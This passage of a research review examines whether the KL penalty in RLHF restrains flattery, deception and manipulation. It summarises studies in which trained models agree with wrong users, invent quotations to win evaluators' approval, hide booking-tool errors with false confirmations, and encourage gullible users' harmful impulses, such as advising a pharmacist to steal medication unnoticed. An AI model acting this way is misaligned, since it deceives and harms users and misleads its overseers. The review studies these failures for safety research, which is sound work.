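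Miceli-Barone and colleagues measured the effect of the goal itself by training Qwen3-8B, a small open model, and rewarding it for the share of the gain it won. They kept a KL penalty towards the original model, with β set to 0.001. Training a buyer this way moved the price in its favour by about 45% of the gap between the two limits and lowered its honesty score by about 0.35 points. Training a seller lowered its score by 0.44 or 0.72 points, depending on the training algorithm. With the algorithm that produced the larger drop, the average price was slightly above the most the buyer should have paid.

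The comparison is with the same model before training, so this change came from training it to pursue profit. The penalty did not prevent the change, which is unsurprising at such a low β, but the researchers did not try a higher one. They also replaced each reward with its rank among 16 attempts, so a tiny improvement in price could count as much as a large one. Without this step, the trained buyer's honesty still fell, by 0.30 points with one algorithm and 0.18 with the other.

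It is less clear how much of the fall consisted of false statements. In one example about a bag of salt, the original model, playing the seller, said it was happy to offer a fair price and asked for $5.50. A version trained in both roles said it wanted a fair price for both parties and asked for $7.00, although the buyer's limit was $6.17. GPT-5.2 gave the first seller 2 out of 4 for honesty and the second 0. The two messages are almost equally bland and differ mainly in price. As with the false booking confirmation, the difference is only a few tokens, so a KL penalty has very little to act on.

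## Flattery: agreement with users before and after training

An assistant trained on people's ratings can earn higher ratings by agreeing with users. The KL penalty's effect on this behavior depends on how often the reference model already agrees with users who are wrong. Since 2022, researchers have disagreed about whether that tendency comes from human-written text or from the ratings.

### The dispute over pretrained models

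In 2022, Ethan Perez and colleagues at Anthropic gave language models short introductions by imaginary users, each followed by a question with two possible answers. One user, Alice, said she worked on language processing and thought recent progress in her field had been remarkable. The model then had to agree or disagree that most recent research in the field was on the wrong track. Large models strongly favoured the answer that matched the user's view. The effect grew with model size but hardly changed with the amount of RLHF, and it appeared even in models with no RLHF. Perez's team found this worrying but perhaps unsurprising, because internet text contains many discussions between people with similar views.

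A pseudonymous blogger, nostalgebraist, tested OpenAI's models on the same kind of question in 2023 and found almost no sycophancy in the pretrained ones. The largest of the original GPT-3 models gave the agreeing answer an average probability of about 54%, where 50% would mean the user's view had no effect. Larger pretrained models were no more sycophantic than smaller ones, and only some of the later instruction-tuned models clearly agreed with users.

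Perez's team counted how often the agreeing answer was the likelier of the two, while nostalgebraist averaged its probability. Anthropic's prompts also ended with a few extra words that introduced the answer. Adopting each of these details barely changed nostalgebraist's results. Someone also suspected that Anthropic's "pretrained" models had already learned to imitate a polite assistant, but Perez said they had not. That leaves some difference between the two companies' models or training data as the explanation. *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models* (Yao, Parihar and colleagues, 2026) reviews this dispute and cites a third result, from Google's PaLM models. The large pretrained versions were sycophantic, and instruction tuning made them more so.

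Even the nearly neutral OpenAI models would be a weak safeguard as the reference for a KL penalty. A model that ignores the user's opinion and picks one of two answers at random agrees with the user half the time, so a policy that always agrees diverges from it by only ln 2, or about 0.7 nats. A reference model without sycophancy gives real protection only where it assigns high probability to an answer that contradicts the user's.

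### Following a hint and giving in to an objection

Yao and colleagues argue that both camps were right, but about different behaviours. They tested 13 openly available models, ranging from pretrained models to finished assistants, on multiple-choice questions. In one setting, they put a sentence such as "I think the answer is B" before the question. Every pretrained model moved towards the suggested answer, and moved further when the suggestion came from a professor than when it came from a stranger who was usually wrong.

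Merely mentioning an option had at least half the effect of the professor's endorsement, so much of this movement had nothing to do with respect for the speaker. Compared with mentioning the option alone, the opinion of a professor or the user multiplied the odds of the suggested answer by about 3 in pretrained models and by 7 to 55 in the finished assistants of three model families. The pretrained models' deference may reflect accurate text prediction rather than flattery. In human-written text, someone who states an answer is presumably right more often than chance, so a good predictor of text should give the statement some weight.

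In another setting, the model answered first and the user objected without giving a reason or naming an alternative. Pretrained models mostly kept their correct answers. Finished assistants abandoned more than half of the correct answers they gave with low confidence, and between 6% and 52% of those they gave with the highest confidence. When the user named a wrong answer instead, the assistants switched to it in 61% to 100% of cases.

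This habit of giving in appeared before any preference training. Tülu-3 is an open training recipe that starts from a pretrained Llama model, tunes it on example answers, and then trains it on preferences, which are comparisons between answers. The model tuned only on examples gave in more often than any later version, and the preference training reduced the habit. In the OLMo-2 family, the habit grew at every stage. The examples that teach a model to act as an assistant are therefore a source of sycophancy, alongside web text and ratings.

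That matters for the KL penalty because the usual reference is the model tuned on examples. If that model abandons half of its correct answers when a user objects, a policy that abandons all of them diverges from it by only 0.7 nats on those prompts. The penalty would also penalize training that reduced the habit.

Huang and Cai (2026), in *The Development of Sycophancy in Language Models*, place the origin of sycophancy earlier. They used short moral stories to test 741 saved stages from 30 lineages of open models, where a lineage is the training path that leads to one finished model. In one story, the narrator puts peanuts in cookies for a friend with a deadly nut allergy. The researchers wrote the assistant's first verdict themselves, then compared how often the model changed sides after the user disagreed and after the user made a neutral remark.

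In most lineages, models yielded to users' opinions before any post-training, and later stages raised or lowered how much they did so. For the pretrained version of OLMo-3 7B, an opposing opinion raised the chance that the model switched its answer by 54 percentage points. Most of that effect appeared within 2,000 steps of the developers adding instruction data to the training mix. Pretraining now often includes such data, so a current pretrained model can be less like pure web text than GPT-3 was. The planted verdicts may also explain the contrast with Yao and colleagues' result, since a model may be less likely to keep an answer it did not choose.

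Huang and Cai also found that the pretrained model was a poor guide to which questions a finished model gives way on. After allowing for how each model behaved without pressure, they measured how much of the remaining prediction error other models could remove. For the finished Tülu-3 8B, its own preference-trained checkpoint removed 85%, while a model that other developers had trained from the same pretrained Llama removed only 19%. For six finished models of this kind, the pretrained model removed at most 15%. The exceptions were OLMo-3 models that went straight from pretraining to reinforcement learning, where the pretrained model accounted for 33% to 94% on a pooled version of the measure. Base rates from a pretrained model can therefore mislead once developers have tuned it on examples.

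The tone of those examples may matter as well. *Training language models to be warm and empathetic makes them less reliable* (2025) compared ordinary models with versions trained to sound warmer. The warm models' error rate was 11 percentage points higher when users stated false beliefs and 6.8 points higher on plain questions, so only part of the increase came from agreeing with users.

### What raters rewarded in 2023

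The best-known evidence that ratings encourage flattery comes from Anthropic. In *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023) used GPT-4 to describe the pairs of replies in 15,000 human comparisons by 23 features, such as truthfulness and empathy. Matching the user's beliefs was consistently one of the best predictors of which reply people preferred. Truthfulness also helped, and no single feature changed the probability of a preference by more than about 6 percentage points.

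A weak penalty can magnify even an effect that small. A preference of 56% to 44% corresponds to a reward gap of about 0.24 points. With β at 0.1, the best policy would multiply the odds of agreement by 11.

The team then tested the reward model behind Claude 2 on 266 common misconceptions. For each one, they generated 4,096 replies that agreed with the user and kept the one that an earlier assistant's reward model scored highest. Claude 2's reward model scored these false replies higher than a correction with no explanation 95% of the time. It usually scored a correction that explained the mistake higher than the false reply, but on the hardest misconceptions it scored the false reply higher 45% of the time. Human raters who could not look anything up also became less reliable as the misconceptions got harder.

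Optimising against this reward model had mixed results. Choosing the reply it scored highest out of up to 32 made an earlier Claude model less likely to adopt a user's wrong answer or repeat a user's mistake. During Claude 2's reinforcement learning, the model more often repeated users' mistakes and slanted its feedback towards what they liked. The model was already sycophantic when that training began, and Sharma and colleagues concluded that pretraining and supervised tuning had probably contributed.

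### When optimisation increases agreement

Shapira and colleagues explain why the same procedure can push in either direction. Let *g* be any measurable feature of a reply, for instance 1 if it endorses a user's false belief and 0 if it does not. For a given prompt, their first theorem gives the change in the average of *g* between the reference model and the best policy:

$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi^*}[g]-\mathbb{E}_{\pi_{\text{ref}}}[g]=\frac{1}{Z}\,\operatorname{Cov}_{\pi_{\text{ref}}}\!\left(g,\;e^{r/\beta}\right)$$

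The paper's β is the inverse of the penalty weight, so a larger β there means a weaker penalty. Its factor e^(βr) corresponds to e^(r/β) in this formula.

The proof starts from the best policy, which multiplies each reply's probability under the reference model by e^(r/β) and divides by *Z*, the reference model's average of e^(r/β). The new average of *g* is therefore the reference model's average of *g* × e^(r/β), divided by *Z*. Subtracting the old average of *g* gives the covariance of *g* and e^(r/β) under the reference model, divided by *Z*, because covariance is the average of a product minus the product of the averages. Agreement increases exactly when this covariance is positive. A similar theorem covers best-of-N, with the reply's rank by reward, raised to the power N − 1, in place of e^(r/β).

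If every reply either agrees or corrects, the result depends on three numbers. Let *p* be the base rate of agreement, and let *m*₁ and *m*₀ be the average of e^(r/β) among agreeing and correcting replies. The change in the rate of agreement is then

$$p^*-p=\frac{p(1-p)\,(m_1-m_0)}{p\,m_1+(1-p)\,m_0}$$

The factor *p*(1 − *p*) is largest when the reference model agrees half the time, and close to zero when it almost always or almost never agrees. Shapira and colleagues infer that a model confident in its own knowledge is effectively immune, because it hardly ever endorses the falsehood before training. But this holds only while the reward gap is small compared with β, because the denominator also shrinks when *p* is small and most replies have a low *m*₀. The table shows the rate of agreement after training when agreeing replies all score one point above correcting ones.

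| Base rate of agreement | After training, β = 1 | After training, β = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100,000 | 0.003% | 18% |
| 1% | 2.7% | 99.6% |
| 10% | 23% | 99.96% |
| 50% | 73% | over 99.99% |

A model that agrees with falsehoods 1% of the time stays close to that rate when trained with a strong KL penalty, but ends up agreeing almost always when the penalty coefficient β is 0.1.

Weakening the penalty can also reduce flattery. When the penalty is very strong, only the average rewards for agreeing replies and for corrections matter, but as it weakens, the highest-scoring replies count for more. Suppose that every agreeing reply scores 1, while one correction in twenty is explained well enough to score 3 and the others score 0. If the model starts out agreeing half the time, agreement rises to 58% with β at 1 but falls to 26% with β at 0.5, because the excellent corrections then outweigh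 all the other replies combined.

### From biased raters to a biased reward

Optimisation only amplifies an existing preference for agreement, so Shapira and colleagues trace that preference back to the raters. For each pair of replies, one that agrees with the user and one that corrects the user, they compute the log-odds that a rater prefers the agreeing reply, then average over all pairs. If the reward model reproduces the raters' preferences exactly, this average equals the mean reward for agreeing replies minus the mean reward for correcting ones.

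The win rate alone does not determine the gap in mean reward, because a few decisive losses can outweigh many narrow wins. Suppose that 90% of agreeing replies beat a correction 60% of the time, and the other 10% win only 1% of the time. Raters then choose agreement in 54% of comparisons, but the average log-odds of agreement winning are slightly negative, so the mean reward is higher for correction.

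Raters may favour agreement because it seems kinder to the user, or because they share the user's mistaken belief. If shared beliefs matter, the bias should be strongest when the person who wrote the prompt also rates the replies. Shapira and colleagues conjecture this but have not tested it.

They also propose a correction to the reward. On prompts that contain a false belief, the developer subtracts a fixed amount from every reply that endorses it. In terms of the penalty weight β, the smallest sufficient deduction is

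$$\lambda=\max\left(0,\;\beta\ln\frac{m_1}{m_0}\right)$$

The exaggerated claim about the sleep remedy had a one-point advantage, so λ is one point. After training, the claim would then appear in 5% of replies, as it did before, instead of 99.9%. Shapira and colleagues prove that, among all policies that agree no more often than the reference model, the resulting policy has the smallest KL divergence from the one ordinary RLHF would produce. It should therefore keep as much as possible of RLHF's other effects.

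The correction only returns agreement to its base rate, so it cannot fix a reference model that already gives in to users half the time. It also needs a program that can detect agreement and identify false beliefs. Optimisation would tend to push the policy towards cases the program misses, for instance selecting facts that favour the user instead of endorsing the claim outright. The paper does not test the correction, but it cites earlier work in which subtracting a measure of agreement from the reward reduced sycophancy under best-of-N.

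### How often reward models favour agreement

Shapira and colleagues measured how common the bias is using factual questions in which the user suggested a wrong answer or challenged the model's first answer. For each prompt, they generated 64 replies with an instruction to support the user and 64 with an instruction to be accurate. They scored the replies with three open reward models of 0.4 to 7 billion parameters.

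The three reward models gave agreement a higher average score than correction on roughly 30% to 40% of prompts. The proportion was similar for all three, and slightly higher when the user challenged an earlier answer. On the remaining prompts, the models scored correction higher, so they were not biased towards agreement in general.

The researchers then used best-of-N to choose among replies from a different model, which its developers had tuned only on examples. As N grew, agreement became more common on prompts where the reward favoured it and less common on the others, as the theory predicts. Across all prompts, a version of the model trained with PPO also agreed with users more often than the version it started from.

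The measured gaps may partly reflect style. An instruction to support the user probably produces warmer and more assured replies, and the reward models may score those qualities highly whether or not a reply agrees with the user. Some prompts are also odd tests of truthfulness, such as one shown in the paper that asks the model for its favourite colour and suggests blue. Because the researchers deliberately produced equal numbers of agreeing and correcting replies, the scores show the reward gap but not the base rate of agreement, which the two-group formula also requires.

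### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

The most prominent failure of this kind in a deployed product began on 24 April 2025, when OpenAI started releasing an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT. The new version flattered users, endorsed their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive acts. OpenAI changed the model's system prompt on the night of 27 April and began restoring the previous version the next day, which took about 24 hours.

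OpenAI's first explanation, in *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, was that it had "focused too much on short-term feedback". A few days later, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explained that the update had combined several changes, involving user feedback, memory and newer data, that had each looked beneficial alone. One added a reward based on ChatGPT's thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons. OpenAI believed that together the changes had weakened its primary reward signal, "which had been holding sycophancy in check".

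A hypothetical example shows how a modest new signal could have this effect. The numbers are invented because OpenAI published no weights or rates. Suppose the primary signal scores corrections 0.2 points above agreement, and user feedback adds 0.3 points to agreement, putting it 0.1 points ahead. With β at 0.1 and a reference model that agrees half the time, the best policy would agree in 12% of replies without the user feedback and 73% with it.

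Neither statement mentions a KL penalty or a reference model. The training may have included a penalty, but no public information shows how strong it was or which reference model it used, so the episode can't be used to measure what a penalty does. OpenAI attributed both the flattery and the earlier safeguard against it to the reward. The thumbs-up signal also fits the conjecture about raters who judge replies to their own prompts, because ChatGPT users do this when they press the button.

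Users' approval also helped the update get through testing. OpenAI's standard evaluations looked good, and the small group of users who tried the model seemed to like it. Some expert testers felt that its behaviour was slightly off, but the company had no specific test for sycophancy before deployment. It released the model because the evaluations and users' reactions were positive.

### People and models answering the same questions

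If models had only learned to flatter from people, we might expect them to flatter about as much as people do. *Social Sycophancy* (Cheng, Yu and colleagues, 2025) compared eight models' answers to 3,027 requests for personal advice with human answers from existing collections. GPT-4o labelled whether each answer showed certain behaviours that protect the asker's self-image, and its labels agreed well with those of human annotators.

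The table shows the average rates. Its last column gives the smallest KL divergence needed to move a policy from the human rate to the models' rate.

| Behaviour | People | Models | Divergence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Comforts the asker without criticism | 22% | 76% | 0.66 nats |
| Hedges instead of advising directly | 20% | 87% | 1.04 nats |
| Suggests only coping or reflection | 17% | 53% | 0.34 nats |
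| Accepts the asker's assumptions | 60% | 90% | 0.23 nats |

*Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2025), a later study by an overlapping team, used the same set of advice questions. People's replies explicitly endorsed what the asker had done in 39% of cases, and 11 models did so 47% more. The models also sided with the writer in 51% of 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they have behaved badly. The researchers chose only posts where the community's verdict went against the writer, which set the human rate at zero, although individual commenters presumably disagreed with some of those verdicts.

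The same study helps explain where the extra flattery comes from. In two experiments with 1,604 participants, people rated sycophantic replies about 9% higher in quality than replies that did not take the user's side. They also trusted the sycophantic model more, even though it made them less willing to repair a conflict. The increase in rated quality was about the same whether participants judged a reply to an invented dilemma or discussed a conflict of their own. This doesn't support the idea that people reward agreement more when the prompt is their own, although the two experiments differed in other ways.

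These comparisons count against the simplest argument that a tie to human text cannot restrain flattery, which is that people flatter too. If the reference model wrote as these people did, a heavier penalty would pull the policy back towards their lower rates. Raising the rate of uncritical comfort from 22% to 76% multiplies its odds by about 11, which happens to match the effect of a 56% preference among raters when β is 0.1. Doubling β would reduce the factor to about 3.4, and the optimised policy would then comfort askers uncritically in 49% of replies.

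A typical penalty would do little to prevent the divergences in the table. With β at 0.05, a divergence of 0.66 nats reduces the reward by only 0.03 points. Restoring the human rate would require either a much heavier penalty, which would also hold back useful changes, or a reward that no longer favoured comfort.

Which people the reference model resembles also matters. The human replies in these studies were popular Reddit answers and professional columns, whose authors were writing to strangers and had little reason to spare their feelings. A friend asked the same question in person would probably be gentler. Results also depend on how flattery is measured. *Social sycophancy differs across access modes of large language models* (2026) notes that Google's Gemini ranked as the most sycophantic model on a test of agreement about facts but the least on Cheng and colleagues' test of advice.

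Neither comparison with people included pretrained models, so it is unknown how much of the gap already exists in the models developers use as references. If a model tuned on a polite assistant's answers already comforts askers in 76% of its replies, a stronger KL penalty toward that model would keep the rate near 76%.

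## Models trained on ratings that learned to mislead the raters

A flattering reply tells people what they already believe. Two experiments published in 2024 examined whether training on approval can also teach a model to make people believe something false. One tested its models on human evaluators, and the other trained its models on feedback from simulated users.

### Convincing people of wrong answers

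Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, chose two tasks with known right answers so that they could compare what people approved with what was correct. In the reading comprehension task, the model was given a question with two possible answers and a passage of about 5,000 tokens, and had to pick an answer and argue for it. In the programming task, a program counted as correct if it passed all of the unit tests for its problem, which are automatic checks of the program's output. Each problem had 34 tests on average.

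For the reading task, the researchers first trained Llama-2-7B to imitate 531 answers and arguments from an earlier study of debate. They then applied RLHF with one of two reward models. The first was trained on people's verdicts on arguments about such passages, and the second on about 39,000 comparisons from Chatbot Arena, a website where users choose between two models' replies.

The programming task had too few human verdicts to train a reward model. In a pilot study, people judged programs largely by writing two or three simple tests, so the researchers rewarded any program that passed the two easiest tests for its problem. This reward matched people's verdicts almost as well as people agreed with one another.

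Thirty-five experienced readers and ten programming students then judged replies from before and after RLHF, without knowing which model had written each one. The readers had three minutes per question, enough to read perhaps a fifth of the passage. The students had ten minutes and could run the code. Both groups earned more for correct verdicts.

Correctness barely changed, but approval rose in every case. The last column of the table shows how often evaluators accepted replies where both versions of the model were wrong.

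| Task and reward | Rise in approval | Evaluators' error rate | Wrong replies accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, task-specific reward model | 6.0 points | 42.9% to 58.5% | 41.0% to 65.1% |
| Reading, Chatbot Arena reward model | 9.4 points | 40.8% to 48.2% | 46.7% to 70.2% |
| Programming, two easy tests | 14.3 points | 31.3% to 45.7% | 29.6% to 47.9% |

Readers used the full three minutes for both versions, and programmers spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs than on the original's, so carelessness doesn't explain their errors. When the researchers ran the same training with true correctness as the reward, correctness improved and the acceptance of wrong replies rose much less. This suggests that the flawed rewards caused most of the effect.

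### How the models won approval

The reading model invented evidence both before and after RLHF. The earlier inventions were sometimes nonsensical or irrelevant, and evaluators noticed, but the later ones were more convincing. When asked about the funding of open-access journals, the trained model supported its answer with made-up quotations about economic gains worth billions of dollars. The evaluator agreed with the answer and gave the statistics as a reason.

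The trained model also picked out genuine lines that seemed to support a wrong answer. It defended the same answer throughout, whereas the original model sometimes switched from one answer to the other. Its faulty reasoning was harder to spot because each step seemed to follow from the last. Lawyers, salesmen and students use these tactics too, and their readers have the same trouble checking them.

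The programming results look less like human deceit. Incorrect programs from the trained model could pass all of the three to five tests an evaluator wrote, while those from the original model typically failed the first. In one pair, the trained model's program passed only 26.8% of the full set of tests, against 58.3% for the original's, but the evaluator accepted only the trained model's program. The trained model's code was also more tangled, with fewer helper functions, so evaluators gave up reading it and relied on their tests.

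Programmers sometimes write code that only satisfies the tests. But the reward here was for passing two easy tests, so a program that handled only easy cases would earn it. Nothing in the reward directly favoured unreadable code, which may have been a side effect.

### A model that could not see the passage

Chandna, Fluri and Carroll (2026), in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, set out to build on this work and found serious problems in its code. The code cut the passages so short that, by GPT-4o's estimate, 86% to 88% of them no longer contained enough information to answer the question. The reward models were not given the passage, so they scored each argument using only the question, the two answers and the argument itself.

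Under those conditions, the policy usually couldn't find the right answer and the reward model couldn't have recognised it, so the policy could only learn to sound right. The original model was correct about 52% of the time, barely better than a coin toss. The version that Chandna and colleagues downloaded chose answer B in 88.5% of cases. After they repeated the training, the policy gave the same letter almost every time.

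They then reran the experiment with the Chatbot Arena type of reward model. They gave both models the full passage, replaced Llama 2 with Llama 3.1, and had the policy reason before answering. Accuracy rose to about 72%, and the reward rose too.

To isolate the effect of the missing text, they removed it again but kept the other changes. Accuracy stayed near chance but no longer fell while the reward rose, so the model no longer met their definition of reward hacking. This fits badly with their claim that the missing information entirely explains the hacking, since the new model or the new prompt was enough to stop it. Their definition is also narrow, because it doesn't cover a model that becomes better at defending wrong answers while its accuracy stays level, as Wen and colleagues reported.

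The original team replied in another version of the critique, *Do Language Models Really Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*. They said that popular training software often truncates text and that many companies cannot afford to train on long passages. They had withheld the passage from the reward model to imitate people who have no time to check a long article. That defence is only partly convincing, because a person in a hurry can still look up one quotation. An appendix table in the original paper lists the reward model's input without the passage, but the text never explains the choice or mentions the truncation.

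Chandna and colleagues did not repeat the human measurements, so their critique does not change the finding that people accepted more wrong answers after this training. It does cast doubt on whether ordinary RLHF, with a reward model able to check the facts, would produce the same effect. The critique affects the programming result less. About a third of the problem descriptions were cut short, and a limit of 384 tokens on each program may have encouraged dense code. Chandna and colleagues did not rerun that training, but they would be somewhat surprised if these faults explained most of the effect.

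*Machine Bullshit* (2025) separately reports that RLHF made two Llama models systematically more indifferent to the truth of what they wrote.

### Four kinds of conversation

Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception When Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, studied training on approval from users instead of paid evaluators. They started from Llama-3-8B-Instruct, which its developers had already trained to be safe. A language model played the user and rated each reply from 1 to 10. In each round, the researchers treated the best-rated sixteenth of conversations as thumbs up and the worst-rated sixteenth as thumbs down, trained the model on both, and collected new conversations from the updated model.

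They built four settings:

- In therapy conversations, users wanted to give in to a harmful impulse, such as gambling or violence, and rated the assistant highly for supporting them. The assistant learned to encourage them.
- In booking conversations, the assistant's booking tool returned an error that the user could not see, and users gave low ratings when they heard about it. The assistant learned to hide the error.
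- In advice conversations, users were unsure whether to try something harmful, such as smoking. If they did, they enjoyed it and rated the rest of the conversation more highly. The assistant learned to leave out the drawbacks.
- In political conversations, users revealed their opinions through their questions. The assistant already tended to agree with them, and learned to agree strongly even with extreme views.

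In the booking conversations, the assistant hid the error by saying that the booking had succeeded, by asking for more details as if it had never tried to book, or by trying to talk people out of the booking, for instance by asking whether they really wanted to go to New York in this weather. The false confirmation is a lie under the definition in *Truthful AI*, because training selected a false statement for the rating it earned.

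The therapy replies could be much worse. One user, a pharmacist, was considering selling medication from her pharmacy to pay for lottery tickets. The trained assistant called the plan clever and advised her to watch the inventory so no one would notice.

These behaviours appeared within a few rounds, although the original model had almost always behaved well, except in some of the advice conversations. A rare behaviour can spread this fast. Suppose one reply in 1,000 contains a lie, the lie always earns top ratings, and each round trains the model to write only replies like the top-rated sixteenth. The share of replies containing a lie can then grow up to 16-fold per round, from 0.1% to 1.6%, then 26%, then 100%.

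However, the researchers sampled only 160 conversations per environment in each round, so a lie with a base rate of one in a million would almost certainly never have appeared. The behaviours the model learned must have been more common than that, or the model must have reached them through milder versions, such as sympathy that gradually became encouragement. Similar training produced harmful behaviour in three Gemma-2 models of 2 to 27 billion parameters.

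### Misleading two users in a hundred

Few people would reward a therapist for encouraging them to steal. The researchers therefore repeated the therapy experiment with a mixture of users, most of whom gave sensible ratings. The assistant could read notes on each user's character. For the minority who rewarded harmful replies, the notes implied that the user was gullible or too dependent on the therapist.

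Even when only 2% of users were gullible, the assistant learned to encourage their harmful impulses while still giving everyone else appropriate advice. Human swindlers also look for easy victims, but the assistant did not need a human reason to choose its targets. When half of the users were gullible and the notes differed only in hints about a favourite colour, it learned to mislead the people who liked red. It learned this faster than when the notes described people as gullible, perhaps because a model trained to be safe is more careful with users described as vulnerable.

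The researchers also gave both groups of users identical opening messages, so the assistant could tell them apart only by their replies. It then behaved harmfully in 75% of conversations with gullible users and 20% of those with the others.

Behaviour this selective is hard to detect from the average KL divergence. If the assistant switches entirely to replies the original model gives 1 time in 1,000, the divergence is 6.9 nats in the affected conversations. If those are 2% of the total, the average rises by only 0.14 nats, which is small next to the targets of 6 and 10 nats in the GPT-2 experiments. A fixed β is stricter because it penalises the full 6.9 nats in each affected conversation. But the best trade-off between reward and penalty is separate for each prompt, so the assistant's good behaviour with everyone else does not protect the gullible users.

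Standard public tests of sycophancy and toxicity also did not detect the change. When 2% of users were gullible, the trained assistant scored about the same as the original.

### Safety data and filters

The researchers tried two remedies. One was to mix examples from publicly available safety datasets into every round of training. This did little to reduce the harmful behaviour in the therapy conversations, even when safety examples made up three quarters of the data. It did improve the assistant's scores on the public tests, so a developer who relied on those tests would have thought the model had become safer.

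The other remedy used GPT-4o-mini to filter out conversations in which the assistant behaved harmfully, whatever rating the user had given. The team tried several versions, including one with written principles and one that used the removed conversations as negative examples. Filtering often helped, but no version was clearly best.

In the booking conversations, filtering stopped the assistant from claiming false successes, but the assistant learned to steer users away from booking. The filter often failed to remove these replies, even though its instructions described hiding an error as deception. In the therapy and political conversations, the filter removed most plainly harmful replies, but the assistant still became harmful, apparently by generalising from borderline replies that the filter had let through.

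### How far simulated users can be trusted

Williams and colleagues concede that parts of their set-up are unrealistic. A real booking tool does not fail every time, and people who take up a harmful habit do not reliably enjoy it within the same conversation. In three of the four settings, the simulated user was the same model as the original assistant, which may have made its ratings unusually easy to predict. The experiments show that this kind of feedback can teach deception, but not how often it would do so with real users.

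The researchers did not test real people because of the cost and the ethical problems. They cited the results of Wen and colleagues as evidence that similar effects occur with human evaluators. Micah Carroll, who co-led the study of simulated users, later co-wrote the critique that weakened this support.

Carroll and his co-authors still think that training a model on approval gives it an incentive to mislead, and that the danger is greater with users than with paid evaluators. A model usually knows nothing about the evaluator who will score its reply, but it can learn a lot about a user during a conversation. The GPT-4o update that made the model flatter users fits that view.

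### The penalty in these experiments

Wen and colleagues do not say whether they used a KL penalty. They say only that they trained with PPO "following common RLHF practices" and used the open-source library TRLX. They probably did use one, since most RLHF does, and Chandna and colleagues list the penalty among the settings they adjusted when they adapted the code. The natural reference model would be the one tuned on 531 arguments.

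Even a fairly heavy penalty might have made little difference. Raising the acceptance of wrong replies from 46.7% to 70.2% requires a KL divergence of at least 0.11 nats on those replies, and a β of 0.05 would deduct only 0.006 points from the reward for that much divergence. The actual divergence was surely larger, because training changed much else about the replies. But the original model's replies already contained invented evidence, so training only had to make it more convincing.

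Williams and colleagues used KTO (Kahneman-Tversky optimisation), which has a built-in reference model. KTO makes replies with a thumbs up more probable relative to the reference and replies with a thumbs down less probable. Both effects weaken as the policy moves away from the reference. The weight β controls how soon they weaken, so a larger β keeps the policy closer. The appendix gives β as 0.1 for most runs and reports no other values.

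The paper also does not specify whether the reference model stayed fixed or was updated each round. If it was updated, the penalty kept the assistant close mainly to its own recent behaviour, and small changes could add up over the rounds.

An earlier version of the experiment comes closest to removing the tie, because the researchers fine-tuned the model on its own best-rated conversations without a reference model. The results were similar, though training was slower and less reliable. Since the two methods also differ in other ways, this is only weak evidence that the reference model made no difference. Neither paper can show whether a stronger penalty would have prevented the deception.

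### Experiments that vary the penalty

Research that varies the penalty gives conflicting results, and most of it measures something other than deceit. Liu and colleagues found that their policies exploited a model acting as judge, whatever the penalty weight. They note that this agrees with a 2023 study by Gao and colleagues, in which the penalty did not measurably improve true scores.

*The Persona Hierarchy Model* (2026) reports that a light KL penalty almost eliminated cheating on a task. Without the penalty, the model cheated in 42% to 55% of cases. With a weight of 0.01, the rate was below 1% on every prompt except one that favoured cheating, where it was 7.6%. Heavier weights mainly reduced accuracy.

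*Subliminal Learning as Trait-Direction Drift* (2026) found a steeper trade-off. Its models were trained to imitate another model's outputs instead of being trained on ratings, and some picked up a tendency to give malicious replies.

| KL weight | Misaligned replies | Task accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 26.3% | 99.2% |
| 1 | 20.1% | 96.4% |
| 2 | 9.9% | 91.1% |
| 5 | 3.6% | 87.6% |

A narrower method in the same paper penalised only unusual drift along one direction in the model's internal activity. It reduced misaligned replies to 6.5% with no loss of accuracy. The KL penalty could reduce misaligned replies only by restraining everything the model was learning.

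Cundy and Gleave (2025), in *Preference Learning with Lie Detectors can Induce Honesty or Evasion*, found that models learned less deception when the KL penalty tying them to an honest reference model was stronger. None of these experiments combined ratings from real people, a range of penalty weights and a measure of whether people were misled.

The honesty of the reference model may explain some of the disagreement. According to a theoretical paper, *Verifier Errors in RLVR* (2026), a tight limit on divergence from the reference model keeps an exploit rare if the reference model rarely uses it. Llama-3-8B-Instruct seldom misled anyone in the booking conversations before training, so a heavier penalty might have kept it honest there. The reading model in the other experiment already invented quotations before training and chose the right answer only about half the time, so a heavier penalty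 would mostly have preserved those clumsier inventions.

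## Selecting model replies for political persuasion

Even if the KL penalty does little against flattery and lies, one could argue that it does something more important by guarding against non-human exploits. People have long experience of salesmen, swindlers and propagandists. They recognise many of the tactics, they can ask a friend or read a newspaper, and courts punish some of the worst cases. Nobody has prepared for non-human exploits in the same way, so on this view it is better for training to leave familiar exploits in place if it has to leave some.

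The best-known tricks are well known because they work, which weakens this argument. GPT-2's gibberish fooled a classifier but would not have fooled any reader, whereas the paid evaluators in Wen and colleagues' experiment accepted more wrong answers from the model after its training, even though they were looking for mistakes. Research on political persuasion is a broader test because it measures whether people change their minds.

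### Choosing among a dozen ordinary replies

In *The levers of political persuasion with conversational artificial intelligence*, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) ran three experiments with 76,977 UK adults and 19 language models. They instructed the models to argue for one of 707 political positions, such as reaching net zero carbon emissions by 2050 even if food, fuel and housing cost more. Participants rated their agreement from 0 to 100 before and after a conversation, which lasted seven turns and nine minutes on average. The researchers measured persuasion as the difference in final ratings between these participants and a control group that had no persuasive conversation.

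The team then built a reward model by training GPT-4o on 56,283 of the early conversations. Given a conversation so far, it predicted how persuasive the whole conversation would be. In the later experiments, a language model wrote 12 or 20 candidate replies at each turn, and the participant saw only the one the reward model scored highest.

This is best-of-N selection, and the test isolates its effect because the model stayed the same, all the candidates followed the same instructions, and each was a reply the model might have given anyway. Choosing among 12 candidates can make a reply at most 12 times as probable, so selection cannot have relied on replies the model writes once in a million attempts. By the best-of-N formula, choosing among 12 candidates adds at most 1.6 nats of KL divergence per turn, and choosing among 20 adds at most 2.0. Over seven turns, these limits add up to about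 11 and 14 nats.

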